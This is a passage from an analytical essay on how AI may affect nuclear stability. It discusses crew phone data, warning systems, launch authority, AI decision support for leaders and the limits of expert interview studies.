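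Many interviewees thought nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable in new ways, especially through the people who run them. After a Ukrainian missile strike killed 89 Russian soldiers in the occupied Donetsk region on New Year's Day 2023, the Russian government said the soldiers' mobile phones had revealed their position. An enemy could also buy or steal data from nuclear crews' phones and use AI to deceive or harass thousands of people at once. One interviewee imagined "digital decimation", in which attacks prepared over years would cut a country's ability to retaliate by 10 percent or more.

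A loss of 10 percent would hardly change the position of an American president with several hundred warheads at sea. The data trail may matter more for alerts. In 1973, Blair's crew could take out their launch keys without any satellite detecting it. If hundreds of phones now converged on a missile base at two in the morning, a rival with access to the data could probably guess that something was happening. Leaders would be able to do less in secret before a visible dispersal, although rivals would also have better evidence when nothing was happening.

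Interviewees also often mentioned better warning of attack. More sensors and better software could reduce false alarms and give leaders more confidence that no attack is under way. But developers would need synthetic data, generated by an algorithm to imitate events that nobody has recorded. One interviewee stressed that this would require care.

Shaw and colleagues suggest having several different AI models vote on each warning. As with the paired warning systems discussed earlier, this would help much less if the models shared a flaw, such as one in the synthetic data.

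Their most direct suggestion about alerts involves zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods for proving a fact without revealing anything else. A state might use them to prove to a rival that its alert status had not changed. One interviewee imagined electronic tags showing that large numbers of weapons were still in their declared area, without giving their exact positions. The rival would have to trust that every weapon had a tag and that nobody had removed one. If a state dispersed its weapons for protection, it could no longer offer this reassurance, and the sudden absence of proofs could itself alarm the rival, so the proofs seem more useful for preventing a mistaken alert than for explaining a real one.

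### Who decides to launch

The public debate about AI and nuclear war often mixes separate questions. *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) distinguishes a state's own use of AI from an enemy's use of it to interfere with nuclear command, mislead leaders or threaten nuclear forces. A person can worry about one of these without worrying about another.

Singer is not very worried that a government would let AI launch nuclear weapons, which is the question that gets the most attention. He argues that such a system would have to resist an enemy feeding it false data, which has proved very difficult, and that nobody has data from a nuclear war to train it on. His main argument is that leaders are confident in their own judgement and will not give away the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less likely to. He cites a study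 of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The study is useful evidence about published requests, but China would probably keep a request about nuclear decisions secret.

The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) describes nuclear-armed states as rapidly integrating AI into their nuclear operations. This seems to contradict Singer, but the two claims are compatible if "operations" includes intelligence and planning, because a military could use AI throughout that work and still leave the launch decision to a president.

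There is little disagreement about launch authority itself. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, first published in RealClearDefense, Peters (2026) supports wider use of AI but says humans should never give up authority over military action. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, are much more worried, but they assume that people remain formally in charge.

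Even a firm answer to this question would be little help in understanding alerts, which the written pledges on human control do not cover. Leaders do not always make the decision to alert forces themselves, and Nixon was absent when that decision was made in 1973.

### What advice a leader gets

The disagreement over advice is more directly relevant to alerts. Slovic and Lin worry that AI will deliver warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can absorb them. In their hypothetical exercise, AI correctly detects mobile launchers moving, and an uncertain, worried official thinks this may be preparation for an attack. Better detection would not help this official, who needs to know why the launchers moved.

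Slovic and Lin also argue that accurate information does not guarantee good judgement. They cite a survey experiment that asked nearly 3,000 American adults about a winnable ground war with Iran, in which a nuclear strike on a city would end the fighting sooner and save American troops. Of those shown only a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war, compared with 27.6 percent of those shown only a strike that would kill 2 million. When the researchers showed both strikes together, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40 percent.

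The larger strike apparently made the smaller one look moderate. Decision-support software that lists options could have the same effect. A leader who would reject sending every launcher into the forest when comparing it only with waiting might see it as the cautious choice when the list also includes a missile strike. The experiment did not test this, and its participants were members of the public answering a survey, who may decide differently from heads of government with advisers.

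Peters thinks AI could help leaders understand how a rival will react. He imagines a model that estimates China's response if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. It might give a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the estimate as one input among several.

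Peters's list of possible reactions does not include an alert, even though China says it would raise its alert level under a nuclear threat. American officials who relied on such a list would not expect Chinese launchers to leave their garrisons, and might take the movement as a sign of the nuclear strike that was given a 12 percent chance. A more useful model would include protective measures among the possible reactions and estimate how often they lead to an attack, though there are hardly any cases on which to base that estimate.

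Peters says it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts a rival's reactions better than people do, but nobody has shown that it does in a nuclear crisis. It is also hard to see how anyone could check the figure of 68 percent. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that neural networks, the kind of software behind current AI models, recognise patterns differently from people, which makes their outputs hard to understand. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes the more modest case that AI can help people think differently about escalation and bargaining. AI could usefully list possibilities that officials had overlooked, even if its percentages were worthless.

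The former American diplomat Christopher Ford, in New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, wants to judge AI tools against existing procedures, not an ideal. This seems right, and the result depends on the stage of the crisis. With missiles in flight, a president has minutes to choose from prepared options, so even mediocre software might improve on current practice. An early decision about dispersal usually allows hours of debate among people who know the rival well, so AI would have to be considerably better to improve on that process.

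### Survivability and time

Singer's own worries are about arms races, misjudgement and weapons that leave leaders less time. He says that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons can cut the time to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten, because sensors detect them late. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that gliders shorten the flight by only three to six minutes, but they measure flight time, whereas Singer counts from detection. Infrared satellites would still detect the rocket that launches the glider, so countries that depend on ground radar probably lose the most time.

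Neither figure leaves enough time to disperse mobile launchers, so the pressure comes earlier, when a leader must decide whether to send them out as a precaution. Kimball proposes relieving some of the time pressure by moving states away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. That would make a false alarm less dangerous, but a state that gives up launch on warning depends more on forces that can survive an attack, so its leader might disperse them sooner.

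Experts disagree about whether nuclear forces can still hide. Shaw and colleagues conclude that secrecy protects these forces less than it used to. As one example, they cite Jeffrey Lewis and his colleagues' search for a building where North Korea assembles missile launchers. Lewis's team made a 3D model of the building from a 2013 propaganda video, then narrowed the search to two candidates in satellite images by comparing the windows. But a factory stays in place and the search could take weeks, so this example does not settle Lewis's own doubts about following moving launchers.

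### What the experts have in common

Expert opinion is most useful for identifying possibilities that other evidence misses. For example, no war game tested what happens when an enemy harasses launch crews through their phones, and no declassified file could describe it. Some of the people Shaw and colleagues interviewed are well placed to judge, including two retired admirals who had served as chairman and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But Shaw and colleagues usually attribute a remark to "one interviewee", so a reader cannot tell whether a claim about missile warning came from one of the admirals or from the writer Cory Doctorow, whom they also interviewed.

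The experts are less independent of each other than the number of reports suggests. Lin was one of the 32 interviewees, wrote the October 2026 article with Slovic, and wrote *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* with Harold Trinkunas, so these three sources are not separate warnings. Peters and Singer both respond to Payne's games with language models. Peters was also responding to a July 2026 meeting of Nobel laureates and other experts at the Vatican. According to *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026), the participants warned that AI is eroding human control. The Arms Control Association sent three people to the same meeting.

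Shaw and colleagues also interviewed people close to the project, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative's chief executive, its vice chair and one of the report's funders. Going by their listed affiliations, 28 of the 32 interviewees came from American organisations, and none came from a Russian, Indian or Pakistani one. This is a serious weakness for a question about dispersal, because Russia and Pakistan have much more to move in a crisis than the United States does. One interviewee, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, studies Chinese nuclear policy, but the interviews mostly show what Americans think would frighten other governments.

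Hardly anyone has checked how earlier predictions turned out. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling a weapon. Eight years later, nobody can say whether it has. In a rare attempt at looking back, War on the Rocks asked Scharre and Depp to revisit their 2024 article, which they did in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). The 2024 article argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks, a claim that almost no event could prove wrong.

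Experts could instead give probabilities for specific events, such as a nuclear-armed state dispersing its mobile missiles in a crisis within the next year, but scoring these forecasts would take a long time. If the true chance is 2 percent a year, there is a 67 percent chance of seeing no such dispersal in 20 years, and at 5 percent a year there is still a 36 percent chance. Questions about smaller events, such as whether most of Russia's Tu-95s will still be at Ukrainka next summer, would have answers much sooner, but a good score might only show that the expert knows a lot about Russian airfields.
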